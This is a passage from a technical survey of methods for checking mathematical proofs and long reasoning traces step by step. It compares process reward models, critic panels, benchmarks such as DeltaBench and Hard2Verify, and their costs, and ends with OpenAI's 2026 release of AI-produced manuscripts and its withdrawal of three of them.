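The zeros appear because Nie and colleagues replace any rule that exceeds the limit on false rejections with one that accepts everything and so detects nothing. The original rule may still have caught flawed solutions. The progressive halving described above would also score 0% at the 10% limit, because it rejected 14.3% of the sound proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The single whole reading rejected only 7.7%, so it would keep its detection rate of about 68%. Yet halving has the better balanced F1, because in that measure a large gain in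 detection can make up for a smaller loss of sound proofs.

A strict limit on false rejections is especially hard to meet with the any-flag rule because false alarms accumulate over repeated readings. To keep the overall false rejection rate within 5% across 16 independent readings, each reading would need a rate of about 0.3% or less.

Some models are that reliable on some material. With GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, the any-flag rule caught 82.9% of the flawed solutions without rejecting a sound one, which matched the best threshold on the same votes. With gpt-oss-120b on the same solutions, the rule scored 1.8% at the 5% limit and 45.6% at the 10% limit. The opposite rule, which rejects a solution only if all 16 readings flag it, met the 5% limit with gpt-oss-120b but caught 33.3% of the flawed solutions.

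The rule therefore suits a developer who can accept losing some sound proofs, for instance because the model can easily write another. It is a poor choice when sound proofs are rare and valuable, unless the checker almost never raises a false alarm. OSVerify keeps the useful part of the rule by rejecting a solution for one confirmed error, but it counts an alleged error as confirmed only if there are enough votes for it.

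### Smaller parts, explicit premises or a second check

All of these procedures combine several changes, so their overall scores don't show which change helped. Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of their procedure one at a time on Hard2Verify, still with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Change to the block procedure | Result for locating wrong steps |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the rewritten proof with the original | Slightly worse than the full procedure |
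| One call reads the entire rewritten proof, with no separate block checks | Worse than the full procedure, better than the whole-answer judge |
| The calibrator takes every reported error as real | Worse than the whole-answer judge |
| No rewriting: one call per original step, with the full solution in view | Fewer false flags, but many more missed errors |
| No rewriting: one call per original step, without the rest of the solution | Worse still on both counts |

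The evidence is strongest for the second check. Without the calibrator's judgment, the block procedure did worse than simply asking for a verdict on each step of the proof. Nie and colleagues got a similar result when they added OSVerify's second stage to the block procedure, using gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify. With no false rejections allowed, votes from the block procedure alone caught 0% of the flawed solutions, and adding the second stage raised this to 92.6%. The gain was smaller with a 5% limit on false rejections, from 89.6% to 94.4%.

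This may work because deciding whether a specific objection holds seems to be easier than deciding whether a whole proof is sound. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b scored a flawed solution worse than a sound one in about 68% of pairs. When it judged alleged errors, it ranked a substantial one above a minor or imaginary one in about 90% of pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because people labeled the solutions, while another language model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the alleged errors.

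On Hard2Verify, the calibrator not only checks objections but also grades every original step and may add errors that the block checks missed, so removing its judgment also removes a reading of the whole solution. Its task on the FirstProof benchmark was much narrower. It could drop an objection only by quoting the passage of the original proof that supplied the supposedly missing material, and it could not overrule the block checker's mathematics. The block procedure still found more errors than the judge on FirstProof, with equal precision. GPT-5.5, the stronger model used for that test, may need less filtering of its false alarms.

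Explicit premises appear to help with finding errors. A single call that read the entire rewritten proof did better than the whole-answer judge without checking the blocks separately, so the rewriting itself must have helped, perhaps because it brings out changes such as the one from "not both d and −d" to "all of one sign". Results from the combined method of Nie and colleagues support this. With the same model and the same kind of second check, searching the rewritten blocks gave a detection rate of 92.6% with no false rejections, while searching halves and quarters of the original text gave 83.2%. Sun's results are less favorable, since the detailed lists of premises led to one more correct rejection and one more false one.

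The case that smaller parts help by themselves is the weakest. Checking each original step separately took about as many calls as checking the blocks, 9.3 per solution against 9.9, so the number of calls can't explain the advantage of the blocks. The stepwise version needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many wrong steps as the judge found in one call. Giving the model a step without the rest of the solution was a further handicap, because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and the model can't detect that from the step alone.

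Sun's sentence-by-sentence checker did better than whole-proof reading, but it also kept the second investigation of each alleged flaw, so its gain of two or three proofs could come from either feature. OSVerify tests the effect of dividing a solution more cleanly, because it varies how finely the model divides the solution and keeps the second stage the same. Detection was lowest when the model searched only the whole solution, and rose when it also searched the halves and quarters. Finer divisions added little. In this design, the parts direct the model's attention to passages it might otherwise skim, while the model can still see the whole solution.

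## Long thinking traces with retracted errors

The procedures in the last section check finished proofs, but a reasoning model's raw thinking also contains guesses, dead ends, repeated checks and mistakes that the model later withdraws. Developers still want to check this thinking, for example to choose training data or find out why a model fails. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people annotate the thinking of early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. On average, 27% of the reasoning was redundant, and about 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not help it reach the right answer.

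### Scoring a trace that corrects itself

Uesato and colleagues counted the first mistake and every later step as wrong. That is reasonable for short solutions that never look back. Here is an invented trace that does look back. The task is to count the real solutions of x² = 4x, step 4 makes a mistake, and step 9 corrects it:

| Step | Everything after the first error is wrong | Error propagation and cessation |
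|---|---|---|
| 1. I need the number of real x with x² = 4x. | Correct | Correct |
| 2. x = 1 gives 1 and 4, so 1 isn't a solution. | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Both sides have a factor x. | Correct | Correct |
| 4. Dividing by x gives x = 4. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5. So 4 is the only solution. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6. The answer would be one. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7. Check: 4² = 16 and 4 × 4 = 16. | Wrong | Unclear |
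| 8. A quadratic should have two solutions, so perhaps 4 counts twice. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9. Wait, I can't divide by x if x = 0, and 0 is also a solution. | Wrong | Correct |
| 10. The solutions are 0 and 4, so there are two. | Wrong | Correct |

Step 9 counts as wrong under the older rule, even though it is the most valuable step in the trace. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to penalize corrections. Many training sets instead leave out everything after the first error, so they contain no corrections.

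The last column uses two rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. Neither rule clearly covers step 7, which is true and doesn't depend on the division but doesn't correct anything.

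Even with better labels, whether the whole trace passes depends on how the step scores are combined. If a developer uses the lowest step score, even a perfect PRM will reject this trace because of step 4. Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step, which is high here because step 10 no longer depends on the mistake. The propagation rule also helps when a right answer rests on an error the model never retracts. If the task is to find the largest solution and the model never withdraws the division, its final "4" would pass an answer check but counts as wrong because it builds on that error.

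### Training a PRM on corrections

Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle corrections by collecting two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* accepted 79% and 27%. The self-corrected solutions may also have been longer or harder, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap.

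The team then had a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, label steps under the two rules, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on about 1.7 million samples. They tested it on the steps of 800 long solutions, with correct steps as the positive class:

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new labels | 85.0% | 80.6% | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.4% | 97.2% | 0.768 |
| PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | 86.3% | 37.6% | 0.523 |
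| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.6% | 35.1% | 0.512 |

The lead over the Qwen team's PRM is more meaningful than the F1 scores suggest, because that PRM probably scores almost the same as a checker that accepts every step. Another PRM in the test accepted 99.4% of the correct steps with a precision of 61.3%, so probably about 61% of all the steps are correct. Accepting every step would then give an F1 of about 0.76.

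However, the test favors the new PRM because o1 also helped produce the test labels. Human annotators approved 96.3% of o1's judgments, but they read o1's explanations while deciding.

The new PRM also did better when choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, picking a right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. It's less clear that learning from corrections caused this. In a smaller experiment, the team cut each training solution off at its first error, and accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. Accuracy returned to 79.2% when they added more truncated solutions to make up for the lost labels. On this test, the steps after the first error seem to have helped mainly by supplying more labels per solution.

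Monte Carlo labels become even less reliable on long traces. When two models each wrote completions for the same solutions, the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Many mistakes in thinking traces don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) linked each step of 1,260 traces to the earlier steps it uses, then followed the errors in competition mathematics and science problems. For reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% were linked to a right answer, and 14.4% to a wrong one. A checker that rejects every trace with a wrong step would therefore reject many whose final argument is sound.

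The exact shares are uncertain because language models did nearly all the annotation. The model that drew the links had an F1 score of only 0.65 against the team's manual annotation, and a missed link can make a harmful error look unused.

Lee and colleagues also found that when a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement partway through its reasoning, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Corrections helped on average, but the model often "corrected" something that was already right. To apply the error cessation rule, a checker therefore has to verify the new claim rather than just look for words such as "wait".

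Some false statements in a thinking trace are deliberate. A proof by contradiction that √2 is irrational starts by assuming that it is rational, and a model may try several incompatible options one after another. Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction and more than 2,500 cases of trying options in turn. A critic should check whether the steps in such a passage follow from the assumption and whether the model drops the assumption afterwards.

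The timing of corrections also gives some indication of whether the final answer is right. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. An isolated early correction was often compatible with a right answer, while traces that ended in a wrong answer more often had serious reversals that persisted and clustered late. These patterns can help a developer decide when to stop a failing attempt, but they don't identify the faulty step. For completed traces, a simple limit on length remained a strong alternative to using these patterns.

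### DeltaBench

DeltaBench, the benchmark that He and colleagues built from their annotated traces, has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging about 4,400 tokens. The annotators worked section by section, where a section is a group of steps that handles one subtask, and marked every section that contained an error instead of stopping at the first.

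A critic must list all the wrong sections. A PRM flags a section if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average, because the team doubted that thresholds from short solutions would carry over. The scores are ordinary F1 with errors as the positive class, averaged over traces, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Checker | Mathematics | Programming | Natural sciences | General reasoning | All |
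|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 24.2 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 19.9 |

The ranking is very different from the one on ProcessBench, where o1-mini was far ahead of the other early critics. Critics did well on traces of up to about 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs' scores varied less with length but were lower overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. Critics were usually best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

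These are old models, and He and colleagues selected traces that were likely to contain errors. A later benchmark in *ReasoningLens* (2026) instead uses 130 verified examples of long traces with inserted errors, because natural errors are very unevenly distributed across types. As with PRMBench, the inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### A panel of critics

Wang and colleagues designed the panels of models in *Reasoning Jury*, mentioned earlier, for long traces. Each model first lists and explains the defects it finds. The panel then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, one model rereads the trace along with all the lists and decides which defects are real. In deliberation, the panel members take turns to defend, dispute or withdraw claims. A moderator chooses who speaks next and writes up the defects that a majority supports or nobody contests.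 The moderator sees only the discussion, not the problem or the trace, because the team didn't want it to act as an extra judge.

On Hard2Verify, a panel of GPT-5.4 and four other strong models had a balanced F1 of 84.4, practically the same as GPT-5.4 alone. Two panels of five open models scored 80.2 and 80.8, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The solutions in that benchmark are finished texts, though. DeltaBench is the better test of raw thinking, and the team ran 1,226 of its traces:

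| Checker | Defective sections caught | Flags that were right | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 17.1% | 61.8 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, all flags pooled | 61.5% | 17.2% | 61.7 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 63.6% | 16.8% | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 17.3% | 58.4 |
| Best single run of gpt-oss-120b | 43.5% | 19.9% | 55.7 |

The panel of open models matched GPT-5.4 and beat Claude Opus 4.6, but deliberation did no better than pooling the flags. Only about one in six of the panel's flags was correct. The published rates imply that about 11% of the sections count as defective, while the panel flagged about 43%.

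Many of these apparent false alarms come late in the traces. DeltaBench's scoring ignores flags after the last section the annotators marked, and under that scoring an average of 43.7% of the panel's flags in each trace were correct. The team's prompt tells models to flag every step that builds on an earlier error, so the models may have followed errors further than the annotators did. In raw thinking, the rule for labeling steps after an error can evidently affect a checker's score as much as the checker's skill does.

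The team also had a panel of four open models examine 1,920 AIME traces by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which averaged about 13,000 tokens. The panel reported about one defect per trace when the answer was right and almost five when it was wrong. The most common defect, at 27% of the total, was a long stretch of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. Nobody checked these findings by hand, and the panel sometimes listed errors that the model had already fixed. In one trace, the model wrongly rules out sets that contain consecutive numbers in step 21, then corrects this in step 22 by ruling out only sets with three in a row. The panel still reported step 21 as a minor defect.

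The panel's findings were still useful for correcting answers. Of the 877 traces it flagged, 57.6% had the right answer. When Nemotron retried these problems knowing only which steps the panel had flagged, it got 71.2% right. When it also received the explanations and severity ratings, it got 76.2% right. The team didn't test a retry without feedback, so some of the first gain may come simply from having a second try. Nemotron had a second try with both kinds of feedback, so that doesn't explain the difference between them.

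### Where one step ends and the next begins

What counts as a step varies enormously between these experiments:

| Work | Unit | Average trace | Units per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Steps marked by the model that writes the solution | 12,908 tokens | 26 |
| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2026 | Blocks of text ending in a finished sentence and a blank line | 13,025 tokens | 154 |
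| He and colleagues, DeltaBench | Sections for one subtask | 4,418 tokens | 16 |

The first two rows describe texts of nearly the same length, but one has six times as many steps. Lee and colleagues divide traces even more finely, splitting a sentence when its halves serve different purposes, such as giving a value for x and then announcing a second check. By their count, QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 steps per AIME problem.

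How a trace is divided into steps affects both the labels and the scores. If the mistake and the correction in the x² = 4x example fall into one section, an annotator has to decide whether the whole section is wrong. If they are separate steps, the annotator can mark the mistake wrong and the correction right. Large sections also make it easier to get credit for locating an error, because a flag anywhere in 500 tokens counts, but the reader gets a less precise location. Error rates per step therefore can't be compared across studies that divide traces differently.

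No method of dividing a trace into steps is clearly best. Cutting at every blank line can split a derivation or a piece of code, so Wang and colleagues also require each break to come at the end of a sentence. They avoid having a language model insert the breaks because it may change the text or divide it differently each time. Yang and colleagues trained the model that writes their solutions to mark its own steps. When they applied their PRM to another model's AIME solutions, it chose a right answer for 16 of the 30 problems (53.3%) when the solutions were divided at words that signal reflection, and for 15 (50.0%) when they were divided at blank lines. The choice of division mattered little for picking answers in this test, but the test doesn't show how it affects locating errors.

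### Evidence outside mathematics

More than half of DeltaBench covers subjects other than mathematics, and most critics in the table scored higher on those subjects. The kinds of error and their frequency differ between subjects, so the higher scores don't show that errors outside mathematics are easier to find. In physics, chemistry and biology, 20% of errors were misunderstandings and 17% were gaps in knowledge. A checker can't find a false fact just by checking whether each step follows from the one before. In general reasoning, however, 43% of errors were faulty inferences.

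A wrong step is hard to define when the question has no right answer. Lee and colleagues included debate topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning, and used crowdsourced ratings of similar arguments in place of correctness. *AbductionBench* (2026), which covers reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, marks a step if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. It counts explicit corrections separately. A checker can apply this rule without knowing the right answer, but it will miss a mistake that the model repeats consistently. Lee and Hockenmaier noted in 2025 that medicine, law and finance lacked good test data for step-level checkers, and DeltaBench doesn't cover these fields.

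### Whether the text shows what produced the answer

All these checkers assume that the important steps are recognizable from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by measuring how much each step changes the model's chance of reaching the final answer it originally gave:

importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

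They estimated each chance from 50 completions. This resembles the progress score of Setlur and colleagues, but the target is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong.

In one geometry trace, the model writes at step 220 that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and at step 305 that it may have misplaced point A. The second remark exposed a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The first changed nothing, although it looks equally important.

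Such steps are rare. In the main experiment, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues had language models rank the steps by importance from the text, and also trained critics for this task. A perfect ranking would score 1 on their measure (the area under the precision-recall curve), but the estimates from completions are noisy, so they calculated a realistic ceiling:

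| | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Without training, even the best judge scored far below the ceiling. Training improved scores a lot on wrong answers but little on right ones. Du and colleagues suggest that an obvious mistake is easier to recognize than the idea that solves a problem. The decisive moment in a wrong response is also often where the model states its final answer, which a critic can spot without following the mathematics.

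The main results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode switched off, mostly on mathematics, so they may not carry over to frontier models. A step's importance, like its progress, is different from its validity, so the experiment doesn't show that critics are bad at finding invalid steps. A critic can detect from the text that dividing by x loses a solution, but it can't reliably determine whether the model's answer depended on that division. Someone who wants to rely on a proof needs only the first judgment, while a developer who wants to know why a model gave its answer needs the second.

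A test with moral dilemmas shows that a model's written reasoning can have little effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave the small Qwen3 model, now with thinking switched on, 100 stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases, and in 95% when the prompt contained a hint that the author was not in the wrong. At least one step clearly changed the chance of the final answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In the other 85% of responses with the hint, a critic that checked every step would have been examining text that had little effect on the verdict.

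## What step-level checking costs

Checking a solution step by step costs more than asking for a single verdict. Developers pay for labels once, when they train or test a checker, and for computation each time they run it. People also spend time on the checker's mistakes, either reading flawed solutions that it passed or investigating correct steps that it flagged.

### Making the labels

Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to label the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify, or about 16 minutes per step. Grading took 90 minutes per solution, and review took another 63 minutes on average. At 16 minutes per step, a dataset as large as PRM800K, which has 800,000 step labels, would take more than 210,000 hours, or over a century of full-time work for one person. PRM800K must have taken far less time per step because its problems are easier, but this estimate helps explain why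 Hard2Verify is a test set of 200 solutions and not a training set.

Monte Carlo labels replace the human hours with computation. If a solution has n steps and a model finishes it N times from each step, labeling it takes n × N completions. An outcome label needs only the original solution and an answer check. *Athena* (2025), which trains a PRM for problems that combine text and images, therefore estimates that step labels take n × N times as much computation as outcome labels.

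That overstates the difference somewhat, because completions from later steps are shorter. If the steps are equally long and each completion is as long as the part it replaces, a trace of L tokens requires about N × L × (n − 1) / 2 tokens of new text. With eight completions per step, this gives:

| Trace | Steps | Completions | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short solution, 500 tokens | 10 | 80 | 18,000 |
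| Long trace, 13,000 tokens, coarse steps | 26 | 208 | 1.3 million |
| The same trace, fine steps | 154 | 1,232 | 8 million |

The two long traces match the lengths and step counts from the AIME experiments described earlier. Dividing a trace into more steps locates errors more precisely, but here it makes labeling take six times as much work. OmegaPRM's search for the first error in the 154 steps would need only about 64 completions if none of its tests gave a wrong result.

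*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) identifies the fixed number of completions per step as a bottleneck. Under the hard rule, for example, one success is enough to determine the label. If the model succeeds 80% of the time from a given step, getting the first success takes only 1.25 completions on average, and the rest of the eight are unnecessary. Steps from which it nearly always fails still need all eight.

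*Athena* saves computation by using fewer labels. It keeps a step label only if a weak and a strong model agree on it, and finds that a small set of such labels is enough to train a good PRM. Each step needs completions from two models, so the saving must come from labeling fewer solutions. Sampling more completions per step is less promising, since *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors in Monte Carlo labels mainly to the limits of the model that writes the completions.

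### Running the checker

An ordinary PRM processes a solution once and generates no text. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, a critic could generate up to 32,000 tokens per answer, while using a PRM only required comparing its scores with a threshold.

Most of a critic's cost comes from the text it writes. The whole-answer judge that Barkallah and colleagues used on Hard2Verify read about 2,600 tokens per proof and wrote 3,900. At their prices for GPT-5.4 mini, $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, writing accounted for about nine-tenths of the cost. A checker that only read the proof would cost about a tenth as much at the same prices. PRMs that write a rationale for every step, like the one in *GPRM*, lose most of this saving.

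Dividing a proof into blocks is much more expensive than judging it whole. Barkallah and colleagues ran both methods eight times on each of the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify. The direct judge cost $30.07, and the block procedure cost $264.24:

| Stage of the block procedure | Calls | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the proofs as blocks | 1,600 | $66.14 | 25% |
| Comparing the blocks with the originals | 15,826 | $70.01 | 26% |
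| Checking the blocks | 15,857 | $91.70 | 35% |
| Reviewing the reported errors | 1,600 | $36.40 | 14% |

The block procedure costs 16.5 cents per run, compared with 1.9 cents for the judge. More than half of that is spent on rewriting the proof faithfully, before the model starts looking for errors. A developer with a tight budget might reasonably skip the comparison with the original, which saves about a quarter of the total and makes the results only slightly worse. On research papers, eight runs of the block procedure cost $7.72 per paper, and eight runs of the judge cost $0.76. When the researchers switched to the more expensive GPT-5.5, they rewrote each proof only once and reused the blocks in every run.

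OSVerify, which lists possible errors and then votes on each one, uses about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify. Nie and colleagues attribute 51,700 of these to splitting the solution into pieces, 43,700 to finding possible errors and 91,600 to voting, though they estimated the voting figure partly from a sample of 50 responses. Splitting uses more tokens than finding possible errors, but most of them are input tokens, which are cheaper. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, as with GPT-5.4 mini, voting accounts for about two-thirds of the cost.

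Using fewer votes is therefore the obvious way to save, but how few a developer can use depends on how many sound solutions they are willing to reject. If they allow up to 10% false rejections, a few votes per alleged error are generally enough. When no false rejections were allowed, increasing the votes from 10 to 30 raised OSVerify's detection rate on research problems from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5-mini.

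Whole-answer judging also becomes expensive when a system repeats it often enough. DeepSeekMath-V2 generates many candidate proofs for each problem and runs 64 separate verifications on each. Huang, Tang and colleagues estimate that a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls this way. In their own experiment with Gemini 3 Pro on six olympiad problems, writing the proofs without checking took 129,000 tokens. Checking and revising them until they passed brought the total to 1.31 million tokens with twelve whole readings per check, and to 985,000 with progressive halving. (Both totals count an input token as a sixth of an output token.)

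### The same budget for both methods

A procedure that uses nine times as much compute as a single reading ought to find more errors, so it is fairer to compare it with a whole-answer judge that gets the same amount of compute.

Nie and colleagues made this comparison with gpt-oss-120b on Putnam problems. They counted all input and output tokens, including those for splitting the solutions, and allowed at most 5% false rejections. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, the detection rates were:

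| Method | Detection rate | Flawed solutions caught, of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated whole-answer judging | 41.4% | 24 |
| OSVerify | 86.2% | 50 |
| OSVerify with a trained second stage | 94.8% | 55 |

These results use each method's best setting within the budget, chosen on the same solutions used for testing. OSVerify therefore scores higher here than the 70.4% reported earlier, which is an average for one fixed setting. Choosing the best setting may favor OSVerify, since it has two settings to adjust (the depth of the split and the number of votes) and the judge has only one. But that could hardly explain a gap of 26 solutions, especially since the judge stopped improving well before 64 votes. OSVerify matched or beat voting at every budget shown on all three benchmarks, but the comparison starts at 30,000 tokens per solution, so it doesn't show which method is better for a developer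 who can run only one or two readings.

The trained version also needs less computation per solution. On the research problems in FirstProof-Eval, it reached a detection rate of 58% with just over a quarter of the computation the untrained version used. But training also takes computation. At each of 400 training steps, the model generated eight responses to each of 32 examples, or 102,400 responses in total. If these were as long as its responses on Hard2Verify, it generated about 145 million tokens, roughly as many as OSVerify generates when it checks 1,400 solutions. Training therefore saves computation only if a developer has thousands of solutions to check, although a higher detection rate may justify it for fewer.

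Huang, Tang and colleagues also measured what repeated readings and progressive halving cost per proof:

| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 0.78 | 2,976 | 6 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve readings | 0.87 | 35,676 | 79 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, halving | 0.85 | 7,147 | 15 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one reading | 0.52 | 3,089 | 13 | $0.0013 |
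| Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve readings | 0.77 | 40,667 | 127 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, halving | 0.79 | 11,680 | 31 | $0.0049 |

An input token counts as an eighth of an output token in these comparisons. With GPT-5-mini, twelve readings score slightly higher than halving but use five times as many tokens. With Qwen, halving scores higher and uses fewer tokens. The team's efficiency curves show the same advantage for halving over a range of budgets.

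Barkallah and colleagues compared their methods at equal numbers of runs, although one run of the block procedure costs about as much as nine runs of the judge. They argue that more computation would not let the judge catch up, and their results partly support this. On Hard2Verify, the judge found more errors with more runs but also raised more false flags, so it never found as many errors as the block procedure with as few false flags. On the FirstProof proofs, repeating the judge found hardly any more errors, so it stayed behind even a single run of the block procedure. However, these experiments varied only the number of runs, so they don't show whether the judge would do better if the extra money went toward longer reasoning about each proof.

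There is some evidence that models judge steps more accurately when they reason for longer. Pandit and colleagues tested three models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From the lowest setting to the highest, balanced F1 for judging every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort judgments barely changed gpt-oss-20B's score. The researchers suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so a model gains more from thinking longer about each step than from making many quick judgments.

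Huang, Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with GPT-5-mini, for which repeated readings used tokens more efficiently than longer thinking. The two results are compatible because Huang, Tang and colleagues used the any-flag rule, while Pandit and colleagues used a majority vote. The latter test therefore shows that majority voting is a poor use of compute, but not that parallel checks in general are. It also compared effort levels and numbers of votes, not equal numbers of tokens.

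### Cheap checks first

Progressive halving takes up to seven readings per proof, but with GPT-5-mini it cost only 2.4 times as much as one reading, largely because proofs with obvious errors drop out early. With Qwen, it cost 3.8 times as much, probably because the weaker model missed more errors in the early rounds and so had to check more proofs in detail.

The same idea works with two different checkers. If a cheap check costs c₁, a detailed check costs c₂, and a share s of solutions passes the first, then

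average cost per solution = c₁ + s × c₂

Running a cheap check first saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − s) × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per solution of the first and second checks and s is the share of solutions that reach the second. Suppose the direct judge, at 1.9 cents per solution, screens solutions for the block procedure, at 16.5 cents, and rejects 60% of flawed solutions and 5% of sound ones (both rates are invented). If 950 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, about 430 reach the block procedure, and the total cost is about $90, compared with $165 for running the block procedure on all of them. If only 200 are flawed, 840 reach it and the total is about $158, a saving of only about $7.

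The first check must rarely reject a sound proof, since a rejected proof never reaches the second check. A PRM is cheap to run, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted only 56% of the sound solutions it was tested on in Hard2Verify. A more lenient threshold would lose fewer sound solutions but also let through more flawed ones. OpenAI's o4-mini would have been a much better first filter on this benchmark, as it accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions and rejected 70% of the flawed ones.

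### Human time spent on mistakes

When a checker passes a flawed solution, an expert may have to find the flaw. With a 5% limit on false rejections, OSVerify left experts an average of 46% fewer flawed solutions than whole-solution voting did, and the trained version left 57% fewer. The reductions were smaller on research problems, at 34% and 41%.

These savings can easily outweigh the cost of the computation. On Hard2Verify, voting with gpt-oss-120b would leave about 308 of every 1,000 flawed solutions for experts to read, while OSVerify would leave 153. If an expert needs 90 minutes per solution, as Hard2Verify's annotators did for their first grading, OSVerify would save about 230 hours. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, its tokens for 1,000 solutions would cost about $530, or a little over $2 per hour saved. The time per solution is a rough guess, because experts can reject some solutions quickly,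 but the computation would still be cheap at ten minutes each.

False alarms also take time to check, which can cancel out the savings from a cheaper model. Halving with Qwen costs about one cent less per proof than with GPT-5-mini. But in the manual check by Huang, Tang and colleagues, 18 of Qwen's 20 objections were nonsense, compared with four of GPT-5-mini's 20. A minute of an expert's time costs more than the cent saved. If another model revises the proof instead of a person, a false alarm wastes tokens and may lead the model to change a correct argument, as Huang, Tang and colleagues saw in some of their experiments.

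### What falling prices change

The dollar figures will go out of date as models get cheaper. If all token prices fall to a tenth, the cost of the block procedure on Hard2Verify drops from $264 to $26 and the cost of the judge from $30 to $3, but the block procedure still costs about 8.8 times as much. The numbers of calls and tokens stay the same as long as the model and the procedure do.

The cost ratio changes if input and output prices fall at different rates. The block procedure uses 14 times as many tokens as the judge but costs only 8.8 times as much, because most of the additional tokens are input. If input were free, it would cost about 6.8 times as much. Providers already charge less for input a model has recently processed (a tenth of the normal price for GPT-5.4 mini), but only about 2% of the block procedure's input qualified for this discount. A new model can also change the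 ratios by producing longer reasoning or by raising fewer false alarms that need a second check.

If lower token prices lead a developer to generate ten times as many candidate proofs, a checker with the same detection rate will leave experts with ten times as many flawed proofs to read, and they will read no faster than before.

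## Gaps found in research proofs in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an AI model it had not released. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and offer full or partial solutions to open problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some of the other results might contain errors.

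### The withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, citing the company's announcement, that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying which hypotheses and earlier results they rely on.

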